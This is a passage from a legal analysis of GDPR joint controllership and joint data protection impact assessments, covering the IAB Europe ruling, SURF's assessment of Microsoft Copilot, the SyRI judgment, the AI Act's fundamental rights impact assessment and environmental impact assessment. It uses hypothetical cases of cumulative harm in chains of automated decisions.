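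Under Article 82(4), if several controllers or processors are involved in the same processing and are responsible for the damage it causes, each is liable for all of the damage. Suppose two joint controllers unlawfully share a man's data, causing him 3,000 euros of damage, and the first is one-third responsible. He can claim the full 3,000 euros from the first, which can then recover 2,000 euros from the second under Article 82(5). If the second is bankrupt, the first bears the loss.

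A company is not liable if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Article 82(4) makes each company liable for the entire damage only if they were involved in "the same processing". If a court treats their activities as separate phases, the person claiming compensation may have to prove a case against each company for its own phase.

### The operator of a platform for AI agents

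IAB Europe's position resembles that of an organisation that sets rules for other companies' AI agents. Much depends on what the rules cover.

An organisation that only publishes a technical standard for agents, such as the Model Context Protocol or Agent-to-Agent, has some influence on the technical means of processing, but doesn't decide whose data the agents exchange or why. A rental platform could go much further by admitting only agents that follow its rules, telling them which documents to send and how long to keep them, and earning a fee for each tenancy.

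| | IAB Europe | Publisher of an agent protocol | Rental platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on personal data | Detailed and binding | Message formats only | Detailed and binding |
| Power over participants | Can suspend members | None | Can exclude agents |
| Interest in the processing | Promotes online advertising | Wider use of its protocol | Earns a fee per tenancy |
| Joint controller? | Yes, for the consent signals | Probably not | Probably, for the exchange of applications |

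The boundary could shift if the protocol's publisher also ran a directory of approved agents, required them to log personal data in a certain way, and removed agents that did not comply. Its rules would then look much more like the TCF.

A platform that makes and enforces rules against mistakes like Nora's double deduction has more influence over the processing, and is therefore more likely to be a joint controller. IAB Europe presented the TCF as a way to help companies comply with the GDPR, but the framework made IAB Europe itself liable to a fine. A cautious operator might therefore conclude that it is safer to regulate only message formats.

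Operators have less incentive to stay out of data protection if doing so may lose them customers who want a platform they can trust. Under the CJEU's rulings, an organisation that writes rules is a joint controller only if it also influences the processing for its own purposes. That may not be true of a public standards body with no stake in the rental market, for example.

### Two firms that exchange outputs

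The new screening firm and the landlord had much less to do with each other. The letting agency's AI agent had found the firm in a directory that day. The firm decided how to calculate scores for all its customers, and the landlord decided how to choose tenants.

The firm and the landlord were probably separate controllers on these facts, because the firm could have scored Nora without this landlord and the landlord could have ranked her with another firm's score. This fits the Spanish regulator's starting point for agents that consult another organisation's records, although the roles must still be assessed case by case, as Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* notes.

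The letting agency's relationship with the screening firm is closer to the one in *Fashion ID*. The agency's agent sent Nora's details to the firm. If the firm also adds applicants' details to a database it uses for other customers, and the agency knows this and gets cheaper scores in return, the two may be joint controllers for that transfer. If the firm uses the details only to produce a score and then deletes them, there is less reason to treat the agency as a joint controller.

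It is harder to establish what the letting agency knows when software makes the choice. The CJEU noted that the clothes shop was "fully aware" that the button collected data, but no employee of the letting agency had heard of the new firm. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* asks who the controller is when an agent decides on purposes and means, or when another agent assigned it the task, and suggests that a more policy-driven approach may be needed.

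The Spanish supervisory authority sees less of a problem because it regards agents as only a means of processing. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, this applies to joint controllers too. The argument is convincing for the agency's own responsibility, since it let its agent search the directory, but it leaves open whether a choice no person made can "converge" with the screening firm's decisions. A court could reasonably treat the agency's choice to allow such searches as the relevant decision, because otherwise a company could avoid joint control by automating its choice of partners.

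Firms that exchange nothing are even further from joint control. The chatbot operator and the insurer in the cancer survivor's case had no common purpose. Complementary purposes might have been enough under the EDPB's test, but neither company's processing depended on a decision by the other.

### The harm can fall between the phases

Even on a generous reading, joint control might not cover the part of the chain where Nora's harm arose.

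| Phase | Who decides why and how | Joint control? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency sends Nora's details to the screening firm | Agency, and perhaps the firm | Possible |
| Firm calculates 85 and deducts 10 | Firm | Unlikely |
| Agency passes the score of 75 to the landlord | Agency and landlord | Likely, if they designed the procedure together |
| Landlord deducts another 10 and ranks Nora | Landlord, perhaps with the agency | Possible with the agency, unlikely with the firm |

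Joint control is most plausible for the two transfers, but both were accurate. Nora lost her viewing because of two deductions, one made before the score reached the landlord and one after. No pair of joint controllers in the table is responsible for both deductions.

The IAB Europe ruling leaves a similar gap. The association shares responsibility for recording what a visitor agreed to. If an advertiser then uses her profile in a way that harms her, IAB Europe is not a joint controller for that use unless someone shows that the association influenced it. IAB Europe emphasises this part of the ruling and says it has no influence on advertising, audience measurement or the personalisation of content.

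Joint control of the transfers is still useful despite this gap. An arrangement about how to transmit scores could require the sender to note any deductions already made. That rule concerns only the transfer, but it would have prevented the second deduction. Joint controllers can prevent a later harm in this way if the necessary information passes through the phase they jointly control. They can do little about a harm that depends on something the recipient adds later, such as data from another source.

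A regulator could also use the EDPB's macro-level check to treat the whole tenant selection as one set of operations. This seems reasonable for the landlord and the letting agency if they designed the procedure together. It would be hard to justify for a screening firm that took part for a few seconds and had no say in how the landlord used its score.

### How far should responsibility spread?

The Court of Justice defines "controller" broadly to ensure "effective and complete protection" of the people concerned. On this view, responsibility should depend on influence, since otherwise the organisation that designs a system could leave the legal duties to those who merely use it. The Brussels Court of Appeal reasoned this way when it noted that IAB Europe managed the TCF and could therefore fix its defects. A single website could hardly have changed the TCF's rules for all participants.

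The UK regulator, the ICO, makes a similar argument about AI suppliers in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation on the UK GDPR. Companies that use another company's model often count as the sole controller for that use, even though they may lack the information or expertise to identify its risks. The developer has already made many of the important decisions, such as which training data to use. The ICO thinks that joint control can close this accountability gap, and that many companies that call themselves controller and processor are joint controllers.

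A company might send customer data to a developer to adapt a model for the company's own purposes. If the company has meaningful control over the important decisions, the ICO would treat the developer as a processor. If it doesn't, but the two companies' purposes and means are inextricably linked, they may be joint controllers. The company would then not be solely responsible for risks that only the developer understands.

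Critics object that influence is too vague a basis for such extensive duties. Inside Privacy's *CJEU Decides the IAB Europe Case Expanding the Concept of Controllership* argues that IAB Europe neither received users' data nor had a right to receive it, and did not engage in digital advertising itself. Its claim about data access is open to dispute, because the Brussels Court of Appeal found that IAB Europe could access members' consent records, and the inspectors pointed to terms that gave it a right to do so. But the criticism still matters for standard-setters that have no access, because the Court of Justice's test would cover them too.

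A broad reading can also blur who has to do what. IAB Europe complained that the Belgian authority had mixed up the consent signals and the auctions, so that it was often unclear which data and whose responsibilities it meant. The Brussels judges partly agreed. The authority had described IAB Europe in one passage as a joint controller for related processing, and in another as playing a central role in the auctions "without" being a controller. An applicant who has to decide whom to sue is unlikely to keep track of these distinctions better than a specialised regulator did.

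The ICO also warns against lumping together processing activities that have different objectives or risks, and suggests that separate DPIAs may help to distinguish them. Separate DPIAs make each document clearer, but they make it easier to miss a harm like Nora's, which arises between two activities.

Unequal power is another difficulty. A small shop cannot negotiate with Facebook about the design of a button, and a letting agency may have to accept an AI supplier's standard terms. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020) asked the EDPB to clarify how technology providers influence purposes and means where there is a clear imbalance of power. Joint liability under Article 82(4) is hardest on the weaker partner, which might have to pay first and then pursue a much larger company for its share.

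The case for a broad reading of joint control seems strongest where an organisation can change the processing. IAB Europe could rewrite its rules, and Fashion ID could remove the Like button. The screening firm could not change the landlord's ranking, so holding it responsible for the ranking would let Nora sue another company but would not give anyone the power to prevent the mistake.

An impact assessment may extend beyond the processing that an organisation jointly controls. The Belgian authority ordered IAB Europe to carry out a DPIA covering both the TCF and the TCF's impact on processing in the auctions. The Brussels Court of Appeal held that IAB Europe was not a controller for the auctions, but it upheld the finding that the DPIA was missing, partly because of the TCF's impact on them. It confirmed the sanctions only as far as they concerned the TCF, so the ruling does not settle how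 closely IAB Europe must study the auctions. On the court's reasoning, a platform operator might still have to assess how its rules affect members' later decisions without becoming responsible for those decisions.

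## Joint assessments in practice: municipal cameras, the European Central Bank and Dutch public bodies

The IAB Europe ruling suggests that one organisation's DPIA may have to cover processing that others control. Several controllers can also write one DPIA together. Dutch public bodies do something close to this for software that many of them use, and the European Central Bank (ECB) has asked its regulator how it could do so with national banking supervisors.

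### What the GDPR allows

The last sentence of Article 35(1) lets a single assessment cover "similar processing operations that present similar high risks". Recital 92 adds that assessing more than one project at a time can be "reasonable and economical", for example when public authorities want to set up a common application or platform, or when controllers plan to introduce one across an industry or for a widely used activity.

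Neither text obliges anyone to take part in a joint assessment. Article 35(1) uses "may", and a recital helps to interpret the law but cannot create a duty. If the landlord in Nora's case proposed a joint assessment, the screening firm could decline and write only its own.

Under Article 35(10), an organisation generally does not have to write its own DPIA if it processes data under a legal obligation or for a public task, the law regulates that specific processing, and legislators carried out a DPIA while preparing the law. A member state can still require the organisation to write its own. In principle, a single assessment could serve every municipality that applies the same benefits law.

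The Article 29 Working Party warned that such an assessment will probably need a review before the processing starts. Parliament may have changed the bill in the meantime, and the technical details are often still unknown when a law passes. The organisation may then need a specific DPIA after all.

### Cameras and smart meters

The Working Party's main example of a shared DPIA is a group of municipalities that each set up a similar camera system. They remain separate controllers, but one DPIA can cover them all. The guidelines then require the municipalities to share the DPIA or make it public, carry out the measures it describes, and justify having only one.

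A joint assessment saves work, but it does not necessarily reveal a cumulative effect. Suppose ten neighbouring towns install cameras that read number plates, and a nurse drives through five of them on her way to work. Each of those five towns records her once in the morning and once in the evening. Anyone who combined the records could work out her route, her shifts and the days she stayed at home.

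A shared DPIA would cover all ten towns in one document, which would make this easy to notice. But Article 35(1) only requires the towns to have similar risks, so they could assess one typical town, conclude that two recordings a day reveal little, and apply the result to the other nine. The shared DPIA would then be as incomplete as ten separate ones.

The five employers with the same screening software could also share a DPIA, since they use the same technology for the same purpose. They would benefit more than the towns, because the list of participants alone would show that all five use one model. None could then rate a wrongful rejection as moderate on the grounds that applicants can apply elsewhere.

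In the Working Party's other example, a manufacturer of smart electricity meters can assess its own product and give the result to the utility companies that install the meters. Each utility must still write a DPIA about its own use, because one might read the meters monthly for billing and another every few minutes to predict demand.

Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) is a current equivalent. It is a template for public bodies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs. Each customer has to adapt it. Such a document is useful because a supplier knows its product better than any customer does. But the supplier also wants to sell the product, so a customer should be wary of copying its view of the risks.

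### Systems that interact are often not similar

The Working Party judges whether operations are similar by their nature, scope, context, purpose and risks. The towns' cameras match on all five, but the systems that handled Nora's application match on hardly any. The identity service compares documents, the screening firm predicts whether people will pay, and the landlord ranks applicants. Their risks also differ, since a failed identity check mainly affects people who have changed their names, whereas a bad score affects people with old debts.

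Article 35(1) therefore fits organisations that do the same thing side by side better than organisations that pass results to one another. Recital 92 would fit Nora's case better, because a common platform can bring together companies that do different things. The recital probably cannot extend Article 35(1) by itself, but this may not matter much, because Article 35 does not stop companies from assessing dissimilar systems together if each company also covers what the GDPR requires for its own processing.

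Combining data from different controllers can count towards high risk under the Working Party's criteria. The organisation that combines the data may therefore have to write a DPIA, but this does not oblige the organisations that supply the data to help.

Joint controllers are in a stronger position because they already have to divide their duties. The Working Party expects their DPIA to state which controller is responsible for each protective measure. The controllers should also tell one another what they need and share useful information, without revealing trade secrets or security weaknesses.

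Bu-Pasha (2020), in *The controller’s role in determining ‘high risk’ and data protection impact assessment*, applies this to a "smart city" whose lamp posts carry sensors and 5G antennas. Network operators, app developers, device vendors, data brokers and the city could handle data from the posts. Bu-Pasha expects many of them to be joint controllers and suggests that they settle their responsibilities in a joint DPIA.

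The lamp posts are a more useful comparison for AI systems than the cameras, because the participants do different things with the same data. A joint DPIA would have to stop short of any further processing by customers for their own services, and of any sale of the data by a broker to companies that have never heard of the project. The article makes a legal proposal and does not describe a finished assessment, so we cannot tell from it whether so many parties would agree on one.

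### The European Central Bank and national supervisors

The ECB and national authorities from 21 countries supervise banks together through the Single Supervisory Mechanism. This involves personal data, for example when they assess whether someone is fit to run a large bank. The ECB concluded that it and the national authorities are joint controllers for several such activities. It drafted an arrangement for seven of them, which do not run on one central IT system.

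The arrangement has to satisfy both the GDPR, which covers the national authorities, and a separate regulation for EU institutions, which covers the ECB. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces the second regulation, which contains very similar duties. The ECB asked the EDPS whether every joint controller had to write its own DPIA using its own method. The ECB saw no added value in several DPIAs on the same activity, but pointed out that it is hard for the controllers to agree on a common method.

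In *Supervisory Opinion 18/2025* of 10 November 2025, the EDPS (2025) said that one DPIA is enough if all joint controllers validate it. One of them can carry it out for the others, especially if they all take part in the same stages. Using a common method is good practice, but the law does not require it.

Before validating the shared DPIA, each controller has to check it against its own processing, because it remains responsible for following the rules that apply to it. Suppose a national authority writes the DPIA for checks on bank managers and describes how it interviews candidates. If the ECB also compares candidates' files across countries, it must make sure that the DPIA covers the risks of doing so. The need for every participant to check the document in this way is probably the main advantage of a shared DPIA over exchanging finished ones.

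Under the opinion, joint controllers may also write separate DPIAs if they take part in different stages. This is practical but brings back the problem in Nora's case. If the screening firm and the landlord were joint controllers and each assessed its own stage, the two deductions would appear in separate DPIAs. Controllers that split an assessment this way would need at least a short shared section on what each stage passes to the next.

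Some of the other advice would help with such a common part. The EDPS recommends that the ECB and the national authorities consider exchanging lists of their processors. An authority that receives someone's request about their data should forward it to the right colleague and tell the person where it was sent.

The EDPS also insists that the ECB notify it of security breaches in the joint activities when the legal conditions are met, even if a national authority caused them. Any authority that discovers a breach should therefore inform the ECB without undue delay, so that the ECB can meet the 72-hour deadline. Joint controllers could agree to warn one another about other errors in the same way, including when two of them have counted the same factor.

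### More than twenty regulators for one document

The ECB also asked whether one joint controller could handle prior consultation for all of them when a high risk remains. The EDPS said the ECB must always consult it directly and cannot rely on anyone else's consultation.

The EDPS could not decide whether the national authorities may share a consultation, because that depends on the GDPR. If they may not, one DPIA could lead to more than 20 consultations, and the regulators might give different advice about the same risk. The EDPS said it has no formal procedure for working with the national regulators on these mixed cases. It said it would forward the question to the EDPB, which does not appear to have published an answer.

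The opinion has limited weight as a precedent. The ECB had submitted a working draft that the national authorities had not yet agreed to, so the opinion does not show that the arrangement works. It also interprets the regulation for EU institutions and does not bind national regulators that apply the GDPR. But the two laws are so similar on joint controllers and DPIAs that a company could reasonably cite the opinion.

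The ECB also has an advantage that few companies share, because the arrangement will take the form of an ECB decision, based on the regulation that gives the bank its supervisory tasks. A company that wants a joint DPIA with its suppliers and customers has to persuade each of them.

### Dutch buyers assess Copilot together

The most developed collective assessments come from two Dutch organisations that negotiate with software suppliers on behalf of other organisations. SLM Rijk, a team at the Ministry of Justice and Security, manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. SURF is an IT cooperative that belongs to universities, colleges and research institutes.

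SURF is not the controller when a university uses the software. It writes what it calls a reference DPIA, which members use when they write their own. *EDPB DPIA Template consultation* (Gelpke, Brugman and Kornilova, 2026), SURF's response to the EDPB's draft form, reports that the Dutch regulator has endorsed this approach. *Balancing big tech demands, community & values* (Meulenkamp and Kappetijn, 2025) reports that the members decide which products to assess and that SURF always publishes the result.

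SLM Rijk and SURF published their first assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot in December 2024. Copilot summarises documents, drafts texts and answers questions using an organisation's files and emails. The assessors found four high risks, which the municipalities' security service, the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst, describes in *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025).

| High risk in December 2024 | What Microsoft did | Rating in September 2025 |
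|---|---|---|
| Users who asked for data about their use of Copilot got incomplete and incomprehensible answers | Explained the empty fields and improved its answers | Low |
| Copilot produced wrong or incomplete personal data, and users might not notice | Promised changes to the interface that encourage checking | Medium |
| Microsoft did not document which data it collected about users | Published more documentation | Low |
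| Microsoft could keep usage data for over ten years, so someone might re-identify users | Set a general limit of 18 months | Medium |

These changes took months of negotiation. On 18 December 2024, SLM Rijk wrote in its memo *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) that it had repeatedly contacted Microsoft and suggested solutions, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments. It concluded that government bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR, although small, controlled pilots could continue. SURF advised its members not to allow Copilot, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025).

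Talks began in January 2025. According to de Ranitz's *Microsoft Update*, Microsoft later said that it had completed its measures before a target date of 4 April and that all its commercial customers would benefit. If so, the assessment also protected people at organisations with no connection to SURF.

In September 2025 the consultancy Privacy Company updated the assessment for SURF and now found two medium and nine low risks (*Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education*, 2025). SURF withdrew its advice against using Copilot but still recommended caution. Writing for Microsoft, Kimmijser reports in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026) that both medium risks remained after another reassessment in May 2026 and that the recommendation had not changed.

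Microsoft might have made some of the improvements without the DPIA, but its follow-up letter responded to the assessors' concerns point by point. A single college could hardly have achieved this. According to AKD's *Privacy in education*, the Dutch regulator has pointed out that schools find it difficult to determine and enforce the right safeguards because suppliers are powerful and lack transparency, and schools themselves lack knowledge.

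### What each institution still has to assess

Institutions can face different risks from the same software. Copilot, for example, works with each organisation's existing access permissions. If a college has left its folder of sick notes open to all staff, Copilot could include a colleague's illness in a summary there, but not at a college that has locked the folder. SURF cannot see these permissions from outside, so each institution has to check its own.

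SLM Rijk expected these organisational measures, such as training staff and controlling who can open which files, to demand more from public bodies than the technical settings. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst advised municipalities never to use Copilot with sensitive data such as medical records, and not to give it to staff whose accounts can open personnel files. It also told them to write a general AI policy before they issue individual rules.

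Privacy Company stresses that even the low risk ratings apply only if institutions follow the recommendations, which include blocking Copilot's access to Microsoft's search engine Bing. An institution that copied the ratings into its own DPIA without changing any settings would understate its risks.

A later assessment separated shared and individual risks more clearly. At the request of more than 30 institutions, SURF commissioned a DPIA of TOPdesk, a program for handling service requests. Privacy Company's *DPIA on TOPdesk* (2026) lists nine high risks. Six came from the program's design, so TOPdesk could reduce them for every institution. The other three affected only institutions that used the program for sensitive data. Each institution can therefore easily see what work remains.

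After the assessment, SURF also asks institutions that use Copilot to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data, including complaints about wrongly filtered data. One university might regard a false statement about a professor as a fluke, but if 15 universities report the same kind of error, SURF can raise it with Microsoft as a fault in the product. The companies in Nora's case had nowhere to send such a report.

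### One supplier and many customers

All four high risks arise between Microsoft, an institution that uses Copilot and the people whose data they handle. None concerns what a second organisation does with Copilot's output.

Suppose a university employee asks Copilot to draft a reference for Samira, a student who wants a scholarship. Copilot confuses her with someone else and writes that she repeated a year. The employee overlooks the mistake. The foundation that awards the scholarship uses Copilot to summarise 400 references. The summary of Samira's reference mentions only the repeated year. A careful employee at the foundation compares the summary with the reference and finds that they agree.

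The university and the foundation may both have followed the advice to check what Copilot produces, the university less successfully. The foundation's check cannot find the mistake because the reference already contains it. A collective DPIA could cover such a case if the people writing it asked where the texts go next. They would be well placed to ask, since they know that many of the organisations that write to one another use the same product.

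The Copilot assessments also show how much work a thorough DPIA takes. The September 2025 update has 217 pages, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. The testers intercepted network traffic and found that the software sends Microsoft 208 types of usage data. SURF says in a presentation of its work that projects of 18 months are not unusual. Few companies would spend that long on a supplier they may replace next year.

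Sharing DPIAs saves the most work when it crosses borders, but that rarely happens. In February 2026 two Danish state bodies, Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, completed *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a 245-page DPIA of the same Microsoft product. Some of this repetition is necessary because the Danish bodies have their own settings and tasks, but the description of what Microsoft collects should be much the same in both countries. SURF would like to go further than publishing its results, and Meulenkamp and Kappetijn describe a fully joint DPIA process with foreign partners as the closest form of cooperation.

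### SyRI linked data from many public bodies

The Dutch government had earlier built a system in which dissimilar organisations really did combine their data. *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or SyRI, searched for people who might be committing welfare fraud. The participants could include the tax authority, the police, the public prosecutor, benefit agencies and municipalities. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, describe how a project worked:

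1. The participating bodies and the Ministry of Social Affairs chose a risk model, which is a set of signs that might point to fraud.
2. They sent their data to a foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau, or Information Bureau.
3. The bureau replaced names with codes, combined the data and compared them with the risk model.
4. It restored the names in suspicious cases and sent these to the ministry.
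5. The ministry examined them and sent risk reports to the participating bodies.

The legislation allowed 17 categories of data. The government kept the risk models secret but gave examples of possible signs of hidden assets, such as owning several garages and having had several vehicles. Each fact could be correct and harmless in the files of the body that held it, and become suspicious only when combined with others.

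Several civil society organisations and a trade union federation sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found the legislation too opaque. The legislation did not require the state to tell people that it had processed their data or submitted a risk report about them. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, because the state had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods.

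The claimants had argued that a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR. The court agreed that a report significantly affected people, though the report had no legal effect. It did not decide whether the report met the full definition in Article 22 or whether an exception applied, because it did not need to do so to apply Article 8 ECHR. The court still considered the significant effect when assessing how seriously SyRI interfered with private life.

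The court might find the Article 22 question harder to leave open today. Under the later SCHUFA ruling, producing a score that another organisation acts on can itself be an automated decision. A SyRI risk report resembles such a score, but ministry staff may have made a genuine assessment of the suspicious cases before sending the reports, and SCHUFA concerned contracts, not investigations by public bodies.

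### What the SyRI judgment says about DPIAs

The Dutch state had carried out one impact assessment for the SyRI legislation as a whole and none for the individual projects. It argued that the general assessment was enough, which is similar to the idea behind Article 35(10). According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the court was not convinced because the assessment was done before the GDPR applied and the state did not explain why each project did not need its own.

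The second reason is more useful for later cases because it puts the burden of explanation on the organisation that relies on a general assessment. This matches the Working Party's condition that controllers must justify using a single DPIA. However, the judges were reviewing legislation under Article 8 of the Convention, so their remarks are weaker authority on Article 35 than a direct ruling would be.

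Separate assessments would hardly have been too much work for the state, which seems to have run only five projects. Each could have had a different risk model, participants and neighbourhood. A general DPIA could describe the Information Bureau's procedure but not show whether a particular set of indicators would mostly flag large families or people who had recently moved.

Someone could have assessed SyRI from beginning to end, because the law named the possible participants, the ministry coordinated them, and one foundation combined all the data. Companies in a chain usually lack such arrangements. The Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, both warned in 2014 that the proposals hardly limited the data the state could collect. The government largely ignored them, and parliament passed the law without debate.

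SyRI differed from Copilot mainly in who did the assessment and what they could do with the result. SURF had an outside consultancy carry out the update, published the findings and could advise its members not to use the product. In SyRI, the state assessed a system it wanted to use and withheld the risk models even from the court. A joint DPIA is unlikely to change much if only the system's promoters can read it.

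### Could the companies in Nora's case do the same?

The ECB, the Dutch buyers and the bodies behind SyRI knew in advance whom they would be working with, and each group had someone who could organise an assessment. The companies that processed Nora's application had neither advantage.

| | Copilot | ECB | SyRI | Nora's application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could organise an assessment? | SURF and SLM Rijk | ECB | Ministry | Nobody with authority over all the companies |
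| Basis for cooperation | Shared purchasing | EU banking law | Dutch welfare law | Whatever the companies agree |
| Participants known in advance? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each project | No, the agent found one that day |
| What did they share? | A product | Tasks, but no central IT system | A central bureau | Only the data they exchanged |

A rental platform could fill the first gap. Like SURF, it could commission one assessment for all its members, and it could make participation a condition of joining. It would know how scores move from screening firms to landlords, so it could ask all members which factors they count. Landlords' associations could do something similar, but they would have less power over the screening firms.

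A changing group of participants is a harder problem. If the platform admits one new screening firm a month, 18 will join during an 18-month assessment. The platform could instead assess the rules for exchanging scores and require newcomers to follow them. This would resemble the Working Party's camera example, in which every town that relies on the shared DPIA must carry out the measures it sets out. A newcomer whose system differed in important ways would need an additional assessment.

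Trade secrets need not prevent this. To discover Nora's double deduction, the assessor would need to know that both companies subtract points for an unconfirmed identity, but not how either calculates the rest of its score. An outside assessor could also see more than the participants do. Microsoft apparently told the Copilot assessors about planned measures that it did not want to publish. An applicant like Nora would have to trust the assessor, because she cannot check what stays confidential.

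The companies would also need to describe risk in comparable ways. The screening firm might call its deduction a low risk because ten points rarely change anyone's category, while the landlord calls its own moderate because the flats are scarce. Neither rating accounts for the effect of losing 20 points in total. Gelpke and colleagues say many organisations struggle with the risk assessment in a DPIA, and asked the EDPB for more guidance on methods. Established methods do not always suit AI either. SLM Rijk began a broader assessment of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights but stopped because the method did not work well for a general-purpose system.

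A joint test would be simpler than a common method. The platform could send a few hundred invented applications through the screening firms' and landlords' systems, changing only whether the applicant's name matches on all documents. If a mismatch lowered scores by 10 points with one combination of companies and 20 with another, someone would probably ask why. The test would require no real applicants' data and would not reveal either company's formula.

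Companies that gain little from a joint DPIA would still bear its cost. Universities save money through SURF because each would otherwise assess the same product. The screening firm has already assessed its own scoring, so a joint DPIA would be extra work, and it would mostly benefit applicants the firm never deals with again. Article 35(1) permits joint assessments but doesn't require them, so the firm could refuse without breaching it.

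## Other legal designs: the AI Act, environmental assessment and the Digital Omnibus

Joint DPIAs are voluntary, but EU legislators have designed other impact assessments differently. The AI Act requires some organisations that use AI to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and developers of large construction and industrial projects must write an environmental impact assessment (EIA). The EU institutions are also working on changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

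| | DPIA | FRIA | EIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess? | Controllers that plan high-risk processing | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Developers of the kinds of project that the directive lists |
| Whose effects count? | The controller's own processing, in its context | The organisation's own use of the AI system | The project together with existing and approved projects |
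| Who has to help with information? | The controller's processors | The company that supplied the AI system | Public authorities that hold relevant information |
| Who receives the result? | The supervisory authority, on request or in prior consultation | The market surveillance authority, normally in every case | The permitting authority and the public |
| Does the project need approval? | No | No | Yes |

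### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

Most of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" AI systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys scoring software is a deployer, and the software company is the provider.

Article 27 requires a deployer to carry out a FRIA before it first uses a high-risk system, if it is one of the following:

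- a public body;
- a private company that provides a public service, for example in education, healthcare or social housing;
- any company that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

The bank in the loan example would therefore need a FRIA, and so would a life insurer that rated the cancer survivor. The logistics company that screens warehouse applicants would not, because it is a private employer, even though the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Nora's landlord probably would not need one either. The new screening firm might, because predicting whether someone will pay the rent is close to assessing creditworthiness.

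Even where Article 27 applies, it may not cover the step that causes the harm. Anna's bank bought a credit score, a fraud score, an identity check and an income estimate. The AI Act's high-risk category for creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and its list of high-risk uses leaves out biometric tools that only confirm someone's identity. The bank itself added up four numbers and compared the total with 240. That step would probably not count as AI, because the Act does not cover software that merely follows rules written by people.

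The deployer has to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups this is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act, using a template that the EU's AI Office has to develop. If a DPIA already covers some of this, the FRIA complements it, so a bank can write one document with two parts.

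All of these items concern the deployer's own use. Article 27 refers to the "specific context" in which the system affects people, so a diligent bank could mention that its competitors use the same model. But the bank would not have to include this information and would have no right to obtain it, as is also the case with "context" in Article 35 of the GDPR.

The AI Act improves how information passes from provider to deployer. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, limits and known risks, and must have written agreements with the suppliers of its components. A screening firm that provides a high-risk system might have to tell a landlord who uses it what the score includes. But the landlord doesn't have to tell the firm about their own deduction, and two landlords who use the same system don't have to tell each other anything.

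Deployers may also rely on an earlier FRIA in similar cases, or on an assessment by the provider. This saves work, but if 20 banks rely on the same provider's assessment, any gaps in it will affect all 20.

The main advantage of a FRIA over a DPIA is that the market surveillance authority normally receives every result without having to ask. It could therefore notice that most insurers in a country use the same model, which no insurer could see from its own assessment. Public authorities must also enter a summary of their FRIA and DPIA in an EU database, which is open to the public except for areas such as policing and migration. Private deployers have no such duty, and Article 27 does not require the market surveillance authority to compare the assessments it receives.

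No organisation has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments to the AI Act have moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 27 covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June that members had approved the amendments, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval the same month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Systems already on the market by the new start date generally fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, though public authorities have a longer deadline. A private bank that buys its software before that date may therefore never have to carry out a FRIA for it.

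### How environmental law counts other people's effects

The Environmental Impact Assessment Directive dates from 1985. The current version is Directive 2011/92/EU, which legislators amended in 2014. Some projects, such as motorways and oil refineries, always need an assessment. For others, such as wind farms and shopping centres, the national authorities decide whether the effects are likely to be significant. The procedure has four main steps:

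1. The developer has competent experts write a report, and can ask the authority beforehand what it should cover.
2. The authority consults other public bodies and gives the public at least 30 days to comment.
3. The authority examines the report and requests more information if it needs any.
4. The authority grants or refuses permission, can attach conditions, and publishes its reasons.

The report has to describe the "cumulation of effects with other existing and/or approved projects". The authority must also consider cumulation when it decides whether a project needs an assessment, so a small project can need one because of the projects already near it.

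Suppose a river can absorb 100 kilograms of a pollutant a day without harming its fish. Three factories already have permits to discharge 30 kilograms each, and a fourth company wants to discharge 20. That discharge alone would be harmless, but it would bring the total to 110 kilograms. The fourth company has to state this in its report, and the authority can refuse permission or limit the discharge to 10 kilograms.

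The fourth company can find this out without its neighbours' cooperation. Their permits state what they may discharge, and Article 5(4) of the directive provides for authorities to give the developer any relevant information they hold. Under the GDPR, the fifth employer to buy the same screening software has no such public record to consult, and no authority has to tell it about the other four.

The environmental rule puts the burden on the latest applicant. The three existing factories do not have to reopen their assessments, although each discharges more than the new one would. Two companies that apply at the same time can also leave each other's projects out of their assessments, because the directive refers to existing and approved projects, not to every pending application. A similar rule for hiring software would have required nothing of the first employer and a great deal of the fifth,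 even if all five contributed equally to the harm.

### Splitting projects to avoid assessment

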